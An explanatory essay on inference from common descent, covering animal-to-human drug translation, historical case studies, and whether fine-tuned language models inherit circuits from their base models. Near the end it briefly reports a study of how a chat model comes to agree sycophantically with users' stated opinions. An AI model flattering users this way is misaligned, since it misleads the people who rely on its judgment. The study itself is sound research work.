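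Ineichen and colleagues calculated the 86% agreement ratio by comparing the share of studies with positive results in animals and in humans, for 62 treatments with at least five animal studies each. A ratio close to 1 means that the two shares were similar, not that most treatments that worked in animals also worked in people. Overall, 79% of the animal studies were positive, compared with 62% of all the human studies and 50% of the randomised trials. Many of the human studies were small, early and had no control group, and such studies can produce false positives just as animal studies can. Treatments for the heart and circulation had a higher ratio than cancer treatments but a far lower rate of approval, so the ratio is a poor guide to whether a treatment will reach patients.

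*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026), a newer and narrower review, examined 1,257 studies of treatments for sudden injuries in rats, mice and other small animals, published between 1990 and 2010. About 20% of the studies led to human trials. Of 83 drugs with enough clinical information to classify, regulators approved three (3.6%) as new drugs for the injury that researchers had treated in the animals. Another 29 had approval only for some other condition. The 3.6% leaves out drugs that never reached a human trial, so it is not directly comparable with Ineichen's 5%. Including those drugs would lower the rate.

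For *Animal to human translation* (2019), Leenaars, Kouwenaar and colleagues looked for every published estimate of how often animal and human results agree. The estimates ranged from 0 to 100%, and the team could not identify what makes agreement more likely.

Estimates for harmful effects vary less. *Six decades of evidence* (Filipova, Fox and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis by a group of drug companies in which animal tests detected 48% of the harmful effects that later occurred in people. When animals showed a harmful effect, people had it too in 43% of cases, and when animals showed none, people had none in 86%. A clean result in animals is therefore some reassurance, but TGN1412 harmed people despite one. All these figures omit the drugs that companies abandoned after animal tests, so nobody knows how many of those would have been safe and useful in people.

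### Poor experiments or different species

A treatment that seems to work in mice but fails in people may fail because the species differ, or it may never have worked in mice. Researchers who know which animals received the drug may judge those animals more favourably, and researchers who choose which animals to treat may give the drug to healthier ones. Entwistle and colleagues found that only 18% of the studies clearly randomised animals by a sound method, and only 34% clearly kept the people assessing the results from knowing which animals had been treated. Most of the rest did not give enough information to tell.

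Experimental conditions can also differ from those in a hospital. Ineichen and colleagues note that researchers often tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, whereas most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes on average, and patients after about 19.4. A drug that works only when given early would succeed in those animals and fail in those patients, even if the two species responded identically.

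Sueur, a researcher who favours replacing animal tests, argues in *The 5% Problem* (2026) that poor study design can't be the main reason animal results fail in humans. He points out that treatments usually appear less effective when researchers make animal studies more rigorous and realistic. He reasons that if poor design were the problem, better studies should predict human results more successfully. But smaller effects in animals are closer to the disappointing results in people, as we would expect if many of the original successes were false. This evidence therefore fits the poor-design explanation at least as well as it fits Sueur's.

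To separate the explanations, researchers would have to repeat the animal experiments properly and compare the results with a well-run human trial. *Methods for randomized, blinded, controlled evaluation of putative disease interventions* describes how several laboratories can jointly run animal studies with the safeguards of a clinical trial. For a treatment that has already failed in such a human trial, the results would point to different explanations:

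| Careful trial in standard animals | Careful trial in animals matched to patients in age, health and timing | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No benefit | No benefit | The original animal result was wrong |
| Benefit | No benefit | The original animals were unlike the patients |
| Benefit | Benefit | The species, or the causes of their disease, differ |

Few treatments have been tested in both rigorous and realistic animal trials. *A comprehensive meta-analysis of exogenous estrogen, progesterone, and testosterone in animal models*, a 2026 review of hormone treatments for stroke, found that the most rigorous studies were usually not the most realistic. For any one outcome, at most four studies used animals with illnesses besides stroke.

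Researchers have done the first part of this test on a large scale for ALS. In 2008, Sean Scott and colleagues at the ALS Therapy Development Institute reported testing more than 70 drugs in about 18,000 *SOD1* mice, with larger groups and better controls than most earlier studies. None of the drugs significantly extended the animals' lives, although other groups had reported that several of them, including minocycline, were effective. The false hope for minocycline therefore came from weak experiments rather than from a difference between mice and people, though weak experiments do not explain why the drug made patients worse.

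TGN1412 is a clear example of the opposite. Randomising the monkeys or using more of them would not have helped, because macaques do tolerate the antibody. So each explanation is correct for some drugs, and we can't tell from the overall failure rate how often each applies.

Records of why drugs fail do not settle the matter either. *Need for NAMs*, a 2026 review by Filipova's group, found that about 91% of the drugs that entered human trials in the 2000s and 2010s failed, and that developers attributed about 77% of failures to biological reasons, such as a lack of benefit or a harmful effect. Groenen objected in a published letter that a drug may show no benefit because its developers chose the wrong target, dose or patients. Filipova and colleagues, several of whom belong to organisations that oppose animal experiments, replied that they had not blamed animal tests for all these failures,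 but that Groenen had not shown that such choices cause most of them. Both sides cite AstraZeneca, whose success rate rose from 4% to 19% after it changed how it selected targets, doses and patients. The company also began to use more tests on human tissue, so its experience does not show which change raised the rate.

### Regulators and funders in 2025 and 2026

Regulators and funders have begun to rely less on animal tests, although this question is not settled. In 2022 the United States removed its legal requirement to test new drugs on animals. In April 2025 the FDA published a plan to phase out many of these tests, beginning with monoclonal antibodies, TGN1412's class of drug. It aims to make animal studies the exception in safety testing within three to five years and to rely more on human cells, miniature tissues and computer models. The National Institutes of Health, the main US funder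 of medical research, announced an office for such methods the same month, and in July it said it would stop issuing calls for research that only animal studies could satisfy. The British government published a strategy for replacing animal tests in November 2025. By June 2026, Sueur had found 86 works that cited Ineichen's 5% figure. Ten of them defended animal research, but none defended current practice without conditions. One critical work observed that laboratories were adopting the new methods without using fewer animals.

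## Whether descent can justify extrapolation outside biology

Levy and Currie call inference from common descent "unique to biology (or near enough)". Biologists can rely on shared ancestry when they generalise from one organism to another. Physicists and economists also study one system to learn about another, but they usually do so by analogy, which requires them to check which features the two systems share.

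People who study the past often explain several pieces of present evidence by a common cause, a single earlier event. Sober and the philosopher Aviezer Tucker have asked what justifies this, since the world is complicated and similar things may have separate histories. Levy and Currie answer that evolutionary theory justifies it for organisms. Because heredity is so faithful, traits often persist from ancestor to descendant, a tendency they call phylogenetic inertia.

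This argument depends on faithful copying and would work equally well for things without cells or DNA. It is therefore unique to biology only if such copying happens nowhere else, and there are exceptions. Before printing, scribes who copied a faulty manuscript tended to repeat its errors. Editors of ancient texts use these shared errors to draw family trees of the surviving manuscripts and to infer what a lost one probably contained. The words "or near enough" allow for such cases.

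### What the inference needs

Levy and Currie do not list conditions for the inference, but their account implies four:

1. A chain of copying connects both the model organism and the target to a common ancestor. The sex chromosomes of flies and mammals, which evolved separately, do not meet this condition.
2. The mechanism itself is among the things copied. Mice inherit the ability to form memory T cells, for example, but not the cells themselves.
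3. The mechanism changes slowly compared with the time since the two lineages separated. Levy and Currie expect this to vary with the kind of trait.
4. Researchers know the family tree well enough. Gene transfer between bacteria can make it hard to identify their lineages at all.

Descent supports extrapolation only if copying occurs, and the support weakens gradually as change gets faster. If the family tree is unknown, two species may still share a mechanism through descent, but we can't yet justify inferring that they do.

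### Historical case studies as model organisms

Philosophers of science face a similar problem, since they often study one historical episode closely and draw conclusions about science as a whole. Critics object that one case, or even two or three, can't support such conclusions. Schindler and Scholl (2020) reply in *Historical Case Studies* (*Erkenntnis*) that such an episode works much like a model organism, and they offer a "phylogenetic" justification for generalising from it.

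Their main example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a physician who investigated childbed fever in Vienna in the 1840s. At one maternity clinic, mortality was near 10% in the division run by physicians who also performed autopsies and about 3% in the division run by midwives. Semmelweis concluded that the physicians were carrying an infectious substance from the corpses to the mothers. After the clinic introduced thorough hand-washing, mortality in the physicians' division fell below that in the midwives'. Carl Hempel used the episode in 1966 to illustrate how scientists test hypotheses by their predictions, and Peter Lipton used it in 2004 to argue that they infer the best explanation instead. Both treated one physician's reasoning as a guide to scientific reasoning in general.

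Schindler and Scholl rely on historical influence instead of biological ancestry. Scientists usually learn their methods from teachers and colleagues, modify them and pass them on. Semmelweis's comparisons closely resemble four methods for finding causes that John Stuart Mill described in 1843, such as comparing cases that differ in only one respect. There is no sign that Semmelweis had read Mill. Schindler and Scholl suggest that both men drew on methods already common among scientists, and that Semmelweis may have learned them from teachers in Vienna who had connections with Paris.

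This kind of copying is real, but it is much looser than the copying of genes. A student has to reconstruct a teacher's method from what the teacher says and does, and may misunderstand it or improve it. Schindler and Scholl require only that methods pass between scientists "with some fidelity". They also consider that scientists may keep reinventing the same methods because the methods are obvious. If so, the Semmelweis case would still be informative, as the aerodynamics of a bird's wing can help explain a bat's, but descent would no longer be the reason.

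They trace particular methods rather than whole traditions, so they deal well with the requirement that the mechanism itself be copied. A biologist who studies cow mitochondria to learn about human mitochondria needs to know how much the mitochondria differ, and the overall relationship between cows and humans may matter little. Similarly, Semmelweis could have used typical experimental methods even if he was an unusual physician in most other respects.

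How quickly methods change is harder to establish. Lipton treated inductive reasoning as nearly universal, like the genetic code. More recent writers have treated Semmelweis's methods more like the bones of the human hand. Other four-limbed vertebrates inherited the same bones, but those bones are long and delicate in a bat's wing and short and thick in a dolphin's flipper. On that view, Semmelweis's work is a guide to experiments in nineteenth-century medicine and biology but perhaps not to physics. Schindler and Scholl call this an empirical question, but they have no measured rate of change to answer it with.

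Scientists also borrow methods from other fields, so their traditions merge as well as branch. Schindler and Scholl reply that merging is mainly a problem for researchers who reconstruct history from present similarities, as some linguists do when they use shared words to work out how languages are related. A historian who already knows from other evidence who influenced whom doesn't need the lineages to form a tidy tree. This is a good reply where such evidence exists, but there is little of it in Semmelweis's case. Schindler and Scholl reject independent invention mainly because his methods match Mill's so closely, so they infer the shared ancestry from the similarity. To avoid this, historians would need independent evidence like that which DNA gives biologists, such as records of what Semmelweis's teachers taught.

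The argument from descent is much weaker in the history of science than in biology. It gives philosophers a reason to expect similar reasoning in related episodes, but Schindler and Scholl accept that anyone who wants certainty has to examine those episodes too.

### How well AI models meet the conditions

AI models meet the first condition better than organisms do. Developers start fine-tuning from an exact copy of a model's weights, whereas a newborn animal usually has some new mutations.

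The copy also contains whatever the parent model has learned. A mouse inherits genes and has to grow its own brain and immune system, but if the parent model has an induction circuit, the copy has it from the start. Until further training begins, the two models have the same architecture and weights, so they perform the same computation on the same input and share every mechanism, including undiscovered ones. This applies only to copied weights, not to other ways one model can acquire traits from another, such as distillation.

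Further training changes a model's weights, and it is hard to say how much of a mechanism will survive. Biologists can measure in millions of years how long ago two species separated, and estimate how quickly similar traits have changed. AI researchers could count training steps or measure how far the weights have moved, but neither is an obvious substitute. A small change to a few important weights might disable a circuit that a larger change elsewhere would leave intact. Researchers have begun to test whether particular mechanisms survive, but they have no settled account of which ones persist. Levy and Currie's argument relies on evolutionary theory for such an account.

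Generative entrenchment suggests that a circuit on which many predictions depend should be difficult to lose, because training penalises changes that increase a model's errors. This protects a circuit only if the model needs it to predict the new training data. Natural selection acts on whole animals, which have to survive and reproduce with all their parts, whereas a model fine-tuned only on legal contracts could lose a circuit it needs for poetry without making more errors on contracts. Developers may notice the loss before release, but only if they test the model on poetry. Even then, if the model still writes good poems, they might not realise that it now does so in a different way.

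Engineers can also change a model's architecture whenever they like, or discard its weights and start again with new random ones. A new version of a commercial model may therefore contain no weights from the previous version, even if the company sells both under the same name. Evolution, by contrast, has to modify existing organisms, so no mammal could discard the genetic code and start again with a better one.

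Because developers change models deliberately, two related models may also violate Sober's condition that they change independently. Suppose two companies fine-tune the same model to refuse dangerous requests. If the resulting models refuse by the same mechanism, that mechanism may have come from the similar training rather than from the original model.

Family trees of AI models are often short. A model may be only one or two rounds of fine-tuning away from its ancestor, so a mechanism has little opportunity to change. Short family trees therefore provide little evidence about whether a mechanism would survive ten rounds.

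AI researchers can partly make up for these problems because the ancestor model often still exists. Those who have its weights can look for the mechanism there instead of inferring it from the descendants.

They can also rerun the training. Nobody can repeat the evolution of mice and humans, but a researcher can fine-tune 20 copies of one model and count how many keep a certain circuit. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 18 of them do, and that the same training creates the circuit in one in ten models that lack it. Suppose also that the original model was as likely as not to have the circuit before anyone looked. The probability that another fine-tuned model has the circuit then depends on what the researcher can examine:

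| Where the researcher finds the circuit | Probability that the target has it |
|---|---|
| In the original model | 0.90 |
| In one other fine-tuned model, with no access to the original | 0.82 |

The second figure is lower because the original model may have lacked the circuit. Both figures apply only if the target's training resembled the reruns, which a researcher can't check if the developer keeps the training data secret. Rerunning a large model's pretraining would also cost far more than rerunning a short round of fine-tuning.

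The last condition, a known family tree, is often easy to meet because many developers say which model they started from. But if the target's weights are public, researchers can look for the mechanism in the target itself and use descent only to decide where to look first. They most need to infer the mechanism from descent when a company keeps the weights secret, and the company may keep the model's ancestry secret too. It could instead disclose the ancestry without releasing the weights.

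### Neural networks as stand-ins for animals

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that artificial neural networks, the broad class of programs that includes language models, have no shared evolutionary history. This might seem to rule out the argument from descent for AI altogether. The encyclopedia is discussing researchers who use networks in place of animals. *Deep Neural Networks*, a paper on computational neuroscience, describes networks as new model systems that can join the fly, the rodent and the monkey, with the advantage that researchers know all their connections. Other researchers place artificial agents in virtual environments and give them tests designed for animals, such as tests of whether they treat an object as still existing when they can't see it.

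The encyclopedia discusses whether such networks meet Ankeny and Leonelli's requirements for a model organism. An animal belongs to a group with a shared evolutionary history, and this limits which species the results can apply to and which features the animal can represent. Networks belong to no such group, so it is unclear which animals they could represent. The encyclopedia cites Scholte's *Fantastic DNimals and where to find them* (2017) for this point. It adds that researchers only partly understand how networks work, and that engineers often give them functions that operate differently from the animal's.

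Hardalupas reached a related conclusion in a 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of Pittsburgh. According to the encyclopedia, Hardalupas argues that researchers have no principled basis for applying results from these networks to a definite class of organisms, and that the networks are more like Krogh organisms, which biologists choose because they make one problem easy to study. On this view, a network that recognises objects might help a neuroscientist study a particular question about vision without being representative of monkeys or any other group.

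This is persuasive for networks that stand in for animals. A network and a monkey have no common ancestor, so researchers have to justify the comparison in another way, such as by checking whether the network responds to images as the monkey's neurons do. Biologists sometimes use organisms in this way too. In 1977 Michael Wade kept populations of flour beetles under different conditions, some favouring selection between groups and others selection between individuals. He did not think the results applied especially to beetles or insects. Levy and Currie regard the experiment as a theoretical model made of beetles, and a network that stands in for a monkey is probably a theoretical model as well.

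Neither the encyclopedia's point nor Hardalupas's settles whether one AI model can stand in for another. Networks lack a shared history with animals, but a language model and its fine-tuned descendant share copied weights. A Krogh organism can also be representative in some respects, as Hodgkin and Huxley's squid was. Similarly, a network that is a poor guide to animals could still be a good guide to models made from its own weights.

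Two language models that started from separate random weights have no common ancestor from which to inherit a mechanism, even if they share an architecture and training data. So any reason to expect the same mechanism in both has to come from something other than copied weights.

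## What AI models inherit and how their family trees are drawn

Two AI models can resemble each other because one contains weights copied from the other, or because they share something else, such as training text or a design. Only copying weights counts as descent in the sense Levy and Currie use for organisms.

### Routes that copy weights

Fine-tuning is the simplest of these routes. Zephyr 7B Beta is a fine-tuned copy of Mistral 7B, a model from the French company Mistral AI. Another team fine-tuned Zephyr to make DocsGPT 7B, which is a grandchild of Mistral 7B.

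Developers prune a model by deleting some of its weights to make a smaller model. Meta reported that it made Llama 3.2 1B and 3B by pruning Llama 3.1 8B (1B means roughly one billion weights). *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compared the weights and identified which layers of the larger model the smaller models probably came from. A pruned model inherits a circuit only if pruning leaves every part the circuit needs intact.

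Developers can also merge models by combining their weights, usually as some form of weighted average. Because the result is close to an average, *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) could estimate the proportions of the parents from the merged model. For one merge with a published recipe, the estimates were within 0.011 of the true proportions. A merged model has more than one parent, so a simple tree can't represent its history. If only one parent had a circuit, averaging may also have damaged that circuit.

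Shared initialization is a borderline case of common descent. Two models that start from the same random weights have a common ancestor, but that ancestor had not learned anything, so they can't have inherited a mechanism from it. The starting weights still leave biases, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a method, SeedPrints, that detects them after training. A shared initialization may also affect what one model learns from another's text, as in experiments on subliminal learning.

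### Horizontal transfer and shared conditions

Bacteria inherit genes from their parent cell, but they can also acquire them from other bacteria, sometimes of a different species. Biologists call this horizontal gene transfer, and it is one way antibiotic resistance spreads. It weakens inference from descent because a bacterium may have a gene that its closest relatives lack. Two distant species may also share a gene that their common ancestor never had, in which case finding it in both is little reason to expect it in the ancestor's other descendants.

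The nearest equivalent in AI is training on text that another model wrote. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its "R1 distillations" by fine-tuning existing Llama models and Alibaba's Qwen models on text from its own large model, R1. The distilled models have weights from one company and some of their behaviour from another. Such transfer can also be accidental. *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out that developers can't easily filter machine-written text out of their training data.

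Training on another model's text makes a family tree less informative, as gene transfer does in bacteria. A tree based on weights would place an R1 distillation next to the Llama model it came from, although it may have learned its reasoning from R1. But text from another model is a weaker reason to expect a shared mechanism than a transferred gene is, because the gene is a working part, while the text contains only the results of the mechanism that produced it. The student model has to form its own mechanism for writing similar text, and this may differ from the teacher's.

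The remaining routes don't require anything to pass from one trained model to another:

- **Overlapping human-written data:** the research group EleutherAI and the chip company Cerebras each trained models, called Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, on a public collection of text called the Pile.
- **Shared architecture and tokenizer:** Baichuan-7B has the same architecture as Llama 2 7B but separately trained weights. Pythia and an earlier EleutherAI model, GPT-NeoX-20B, share a tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.
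- **Shared training recipes:** the developers of OpenLLaMA set out to reproduce Meta's original Llama, starting from new random weights.

Engineers copy model designs and training recipes from one another, often exactly, so these have a kind of ancestry too. But this doesn't copy the mechanisms that form during training. If two models that share only a design or recipe end up with the same circuit, the likely reason is a common selection pressure, meaning that similar data and tasks pushed both towards the same solution.

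### How PhyloLM draws a tree from outputs

Companies often keep their models' weights and training data secret. Yax, Oudeyer and Palminteri (2024), in *PhyloLM*, therefore adapted a method from population genetics that needs only a model's outputs. In genetics, alleles are the different versions of a gene, and populations differ in how common each allele is. PhyloLM treats a language model as a population, because the model can continue the same prompt differently each time. It has four steps:

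1. The researchers choose 128 prompts to serve as genes. Each is the beginning of a line of mathematical text or computer code, cut off after 20 to 100 characters. A good prompt has several plausible continuations. "May the force be with" would be useless, because every model would add "you".
2. They have each model continue every prompt 32 times. The next token would be the natural choice of allele, but models split words into tokens differently, so the researchers use the first four characters instead.
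3. They calculate how similar each pair of models is from how often each allele occurs.
4. A standard algorithm called neighbour joining turns the distances between models into a tree, by repeatedly joining models or groups that are close to each other and far from the rest.

The third step uses a formula from genetics. If P₁ and P₂ are the frequencies of an allele in two models, the similarity is

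S = ΣP₁P₂ / √(ΣP₁² × ΣP₂²)

where the sums run over all alleles of all genes. The genetic distance is −log S. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is one prompt with two continuations. One model produces them 80% and 20% of the time, and another 60% and 40%. Their similarity is 0.94 and their distance 0.06. Two models with identical frequencies have a similarity of 1, and two with no continuation in common have a similarity of 0.

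Yax and colleagues applied the method to 111 open and 45 closed models. They could prompt only 14 of the closed models directly. They analysed the others separately because those models had chat interfaces, which add hidden text to the prompt. With this added text, Mistral 7B did not appear close to the same model prompted directly.

Among the models that received the prompts directly, the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Bloom families formed clear groups, and Llama models also grouped by version and size. For five descendants of Mistral 7B with a known history, the mathematical prompts gave exactly the right tree, while the code prompts gave the right branches but the wrong root. Pythia, Meta's OPT and some Falcon and GPT-3 models were mixed together, although different organisations had trained them. Yax and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on similar collections of web pages.

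The distances also helped predict scores on six standard tests. The researchers fitted their predictions to all families but one, then tested them on the remaining one. Predicted and actual scores had an average correlation of 0.68, which means the distances accounted for about 48% of the variation. PhyloLM can therefore be used to estimate a new model's abilities with little compute. This isn't evidence of ancestry, because models that write similar text would probably get similar scores whether or not they were related.

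### What a tree of outputs cannot show

A tree built from outputs doesn't show which model came first. Similarity is symmetric, and neighbour joining places every model at the tip of a branch, as if all the ancestors were extinct. Mistral 7B therefore appears beside its descendants. The algorithm also produces a tree even when the real history wasn't one, so it can't represent a merge properly.

The tree also doesn't show why two models are similar. With the code prompts, Falcon-7B was closer to Falcon-40B, which has separately trained weights, than to its own fine-tuned version. In *TokenPrint*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) examined this problem by comparing models whose relationships are documented. They gave each model 250 short prompts and measured how much two models' 20 highest-ranked tokens overlapped near the end of their computation. They then subtracted the overlap that appeared when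 the prompts did not match.

| Relationship | Pairs of models | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Same training data, separate weights | 3 | 0.35 |
| R1 distillation and the model it was fine-tuned from | 3 | 0.33 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.25 |
| No documented relationship | 418 | 0.17 |

Models with the same data and no copied weights were thus about as similar as models with copied weights. The first two rows have only three pairs each, and R1 distillations have changed more than many fine-tuned models. An ordinary fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-32B was much more similar to its parent (0.81 before the subtraction) than any pair that shared only data (0.51 at most). Outputs can therefore reveal a lightly fine-tuned copy, but they become ambiguous after heavier training. Wu and colleagues also found that one R1 distillation was slightly more similar to another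 R1 distillation than to the model that had supplied its weights.

### Evidence from weights and documents

Researchers who have the weights can test for copying more directly. In *Training Leaves Traces*, Thakur and Khoury (2026) multiplied together the weight matrices within each layer, removed a pattern that training produces in all such models, and compared what was left. A score near 1 indicates copied weights, and a score near 0 separate ones. Compared with Llama 2 7B, two of its fine-tuned descendants scored above 0.99, while Code Llama, which Meta had trained much further on computer code, scored 0.34. Seven models with the same architecture but separate weights all scored below 0.001.

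They also tested distillation on small language models. Students that started from new random weights scored about 0.002, although they agreed with the teacher slightly more often than other models did. The method can therefore distinguish descent from imitation, which PhyloLM can't. But it works only on models that have the same number of layers and the same layer width, and the score doesn't show which of two models is the ancestor.

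Other methods try to establish which model descends from which. *Witness Overlap* (2026) uses a third related model, somewhat as biologists use an outgroup. Two models fine-tuned separately from one parent usually move away from it in almost unrelated directions. Measured from either child, however, the parent and the other child lie in similar directions, and this difference helps to show which model came first.

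*Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for reconstructing family trees that needs only the probabilities a model assigns to given pieces of text. Fine-tuning makes the training examples more probable, and later descendants keep some of that increase. On 25 small family trees that the researchers made, the method picked the right parent 74% of the time when they had the original training examples, compared with at most about 17% for guessing. The method assumes that no model is missing from the tree and that the researchers know every task used in fine-tuning, which is often untrue of commercial models.

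*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes another method, which uses the order of a model's training examples. Language models memorize later examples better than earlier ones. Because developers shuffle the examples, two models are very unlikely to share the same order by coincidence. If a second model's text reflects the first model's training order, the second model probably comes from the first or one of its descendants. Editors similarly use shared errors to trace manuscripts.

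Documentation covers far more models than any of these tests, but in less depth. Hugging Face is a website where developers share models and can state which earlier model each one was built from. For *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg collected the records of 1.86 million models on the site. One family tree, starting from an IBM model, has 147 members over five generations. However, according to *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), only 7% of downloads from the site go to models at least two steps from their original ancestor.

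Laufer and colleagues compared the models' descriptions, including their licences, languages and tasks. Members of a family were more alike than random pairs, as expected. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent were usually more like each other than like the parent. Random changes would make siblings less like each other than like their parent, so the siblings must have tended to change in the same direction. For example, fine-tuned models often listed fewer languages than their parents and shifted towards English.

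Sober made independent change one of his conditions for inference from common ancestry, and these related models clearly do not meet it. The evidence comes from what developers write about their models, though, not from the models' weights or circuits. About 30% of the descriptions of derived models contain a phrase such as "automatically generated", so some siblings may look alike only because their developers used the same software.

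The records are also incomplete. Bin Adil and Aamir cite an estimate that more than 60% of models on Hugging Face name no parent, and nobody checks the claims of the rest. In July 2025 an anonymous group argued that Huawei had derived its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. The group compared how the spread of certain weights varied from layer to layer in each model and found a correlation of 0.93 between the two, against roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. Huawei denied the claim, and no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

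### Why related models are not independent confirmations

Suppose researchers find the same circuit in ten language models, all fine-tuned copies of one Llama model. The circuit may have formed only once, so finding it in all ten isn't strong evidence that language models in general have it.

Anthropologists call this Galton's problem. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) traces it to 1889, when Francis Galton pointed out that societies can't count as separate cases if they share a history of inventing and exchanging customs. Linguists have the same problem, since languages can be similar through common ancestry or through contact between their speakers. Horizontal transfer therefore adds to the problem. Ten models from different lineages may not be independent if they were all trained on text from the same popular chatbot.

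In the standard statement of this problem in biology, *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method*, Felsenstein (1985) called species from a branching tree "manifestly nonindependent" and showed that ordinary statistical tests exaggerate the strength of the evidence. To see why, suppose 20 AI models descend from base model A and 20 from base model B. All of A's descendants have a certain circuit and good arithmetic skills, while B's have neither. An ordinary test would treat these as 40 independent cases linking the circuit to arithmetic. But there may be only one relevant difference, between A and B, and the two features could have arisen in A for unrelated reasons.

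Felsenstein's solution was to analyse the differences between relatives, which he called contrasts, instead of the species themselves. Once two lineages split, they change separately, so each contrast provides independent evidence. In the example, researchers would look for sibling models where only one had kept the circuit, and check whether the other had become worse at arithmetic. The full method requires the shape of the tree, the length of every branch and a trait that drifts at random. AI researchers have no agreed measure of branch length, and fine-tuning isn't random, so they can borrow the comparison of siblings more safely than the exact statistics.

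A simpler formula estimates how much evidence a group of related cases provides. If *n* cases have an average correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth about as much as this number of independent cases:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives *n* when ρ is 0, and 1 when ρ is 1, because each further case then only repeats the first. Ten models with an average correlation of 0.6 give 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.6) = 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6 independent models. At the same correlation, a hundred models would count as 1.66, and no number of models could count as more than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the same formula to nine models from seven families that judged the same questions, and found that they counted as about 2.2 independent models.

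The correlation, ρ, has to be measured for the feature in question. Models that make the same mistakes on a test may still differ in a particular circuit, and researchers have seldom measured ρ for circuits. The formula also shows only how well the sample represents language models in general. Ten fine-tuned copies of Llama, like ten balls from one of Sober's urns, may be a poor sample of all language models but still an excellent guide to an eleventh copy.

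Choosing models from different families helps more than adding similar ones. Suppose five of the ten models descend from one base model and five from another, with a correlation of 0.9 within each family and none between them. The average correlation is then 0.4, and the ten count as about 2.2 independent models, slightly more than the number of families. Biologists find the same pattern in larger trees. Ané (2008), in *Analysis of comparative data with hierarchical autocorrelation*, calculated that 49 mammal species counted as about six independent ones for estimating a trait of their common ancestor. About 15 well-chosen species, mostly from branches that split off early, would have given nearly as much information as all 49.

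For AI researchers, the equivalent is to choose models with separately trained weights. Thakur and Khoury's test on small language models included 45 pairs, but these came from only three separately trained originals, and they warn that the number of originals limits how much the pairs can establish. Even separately trained models may not be fully independent evidence, because they can share training data.

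## Whether copied weights carry mechanisms with them

A finding about a mechanism in a parent model holds for a fine-tuned descendant only if fine-tuning left that mechanism working. Researchers can test this by comparing the two models, usually a base model, which has had only pretraining, and a chat or "instruct" model fine-tuned from it to follow instructions.

### The same circuit in a parent and its descendants

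*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) examines how the base model Llama-7B keeps track of objects. The model read a description of seven objects in seven labelled boxes and then had to name what one box contained. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing among the seven objects.

They traced this ability to a circuit of 72 attention heads in four groups. One group gathers information about the box in question, two more pass it to the end of the prompt, and the last uses it to find the object. The heads mainly pass along the object's position in the prompt, not its name or the box's label. To check that these heads were enough, the researchers replaced the output of each remaining attention head with that head's average output. They repeated this in three fine-tuned descendants, keeping the same 72 heads.

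| Model | Fine-tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | (base model) | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | Conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of 72 heads scored almost zero, so the descendants had kept the circuit. In the two models fine-tuned on arithmetic, the circuit's 72 heads alone did better than all of Llama-7B, which suggests that fine-tuning had improved the inherited circuit. Copying the heads' internal values from these two models into Llama-7B also made Llama-7B more accurate.

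However, when Prakash and colleagues searched the arithmetic models for a circuit from scratch, they found one with 175 heads, which roughly included the original 72. The inherited heads made up at most about two-fifths of the new circuit, but on their own they achieved almost nine-tenths of the model's accuracy. A researcher who measured only the overlap between the two circuits might have concluded that fine-tuning had rewired the model.

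This evidence covers only one circuit in three descendants of one parent model. The case was also fairly easy, because the training improved the ability the circuit supports and did not favor replacing the circuit.

### Mechanisms that fine-tuning strengthened, moved or bypassed

Several newer studies also found that chat models use the same components as their base models, but to a different degree. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined why Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct tends to agree with a user's stated opinion. The attention heads responsible already contributed in the base model, but the ten strongest early heads had more than twice the effect in the chat model (0.116 against 0.051 on the study's scale).

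*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examines prompts that contradict a fact the model has memorised. Instruction tuning kept the circuit that settles such conflicts but shifted its attention heads slightly towards memory. A brief false statement became less likely to change the chat models' answers, though a fluent false passage still changed them. The paper concludes that safety researchers can study a cheaper, openly released base model and apply their findings to the chat model people use. This is reasonable for locating the circuit, but studying only the base model would have given a wrong prediction of how the chat model responds to a brief contradiction.

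Researchers also look for directions in a model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes for each token. Adding a direction to the activations, known as steering, can change how the model behaves. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Code Correctness in LLMs via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found a direction in a base model that indicates when code the model writes is wrong. The direction worked nearly as well in the chat version, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect) of 0.77, compared with 0.82 in the base model. Steering with a related direction corrected 4.0% of the base model's errors and 2.9% of the chat model's.

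Other directions carried over less well. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors that improve mathematical reasoning and moved them between related models. Base models gained 28–74% as much from vectors trained on their descendants as from their own. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) found that a base model's direction for refusing harmful requests had only a limited effect in the chat model, although earlier work had shown that the chat model's direction also works in the base model. Inferring a chat model's mechanisms from its base model's requires transfer from base to chat. Developers fine-tune chat models partly to change how they refuse, so it is not surprising that this mechanism changed more than the one for detecting bad code.

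Some studies found larger changes:

- *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) followed the circuits for five tasks, including arithmetic, while Mistral-7B and Llama 3 8B underwent fine-tuning, and reports that the circuits moved substantially.
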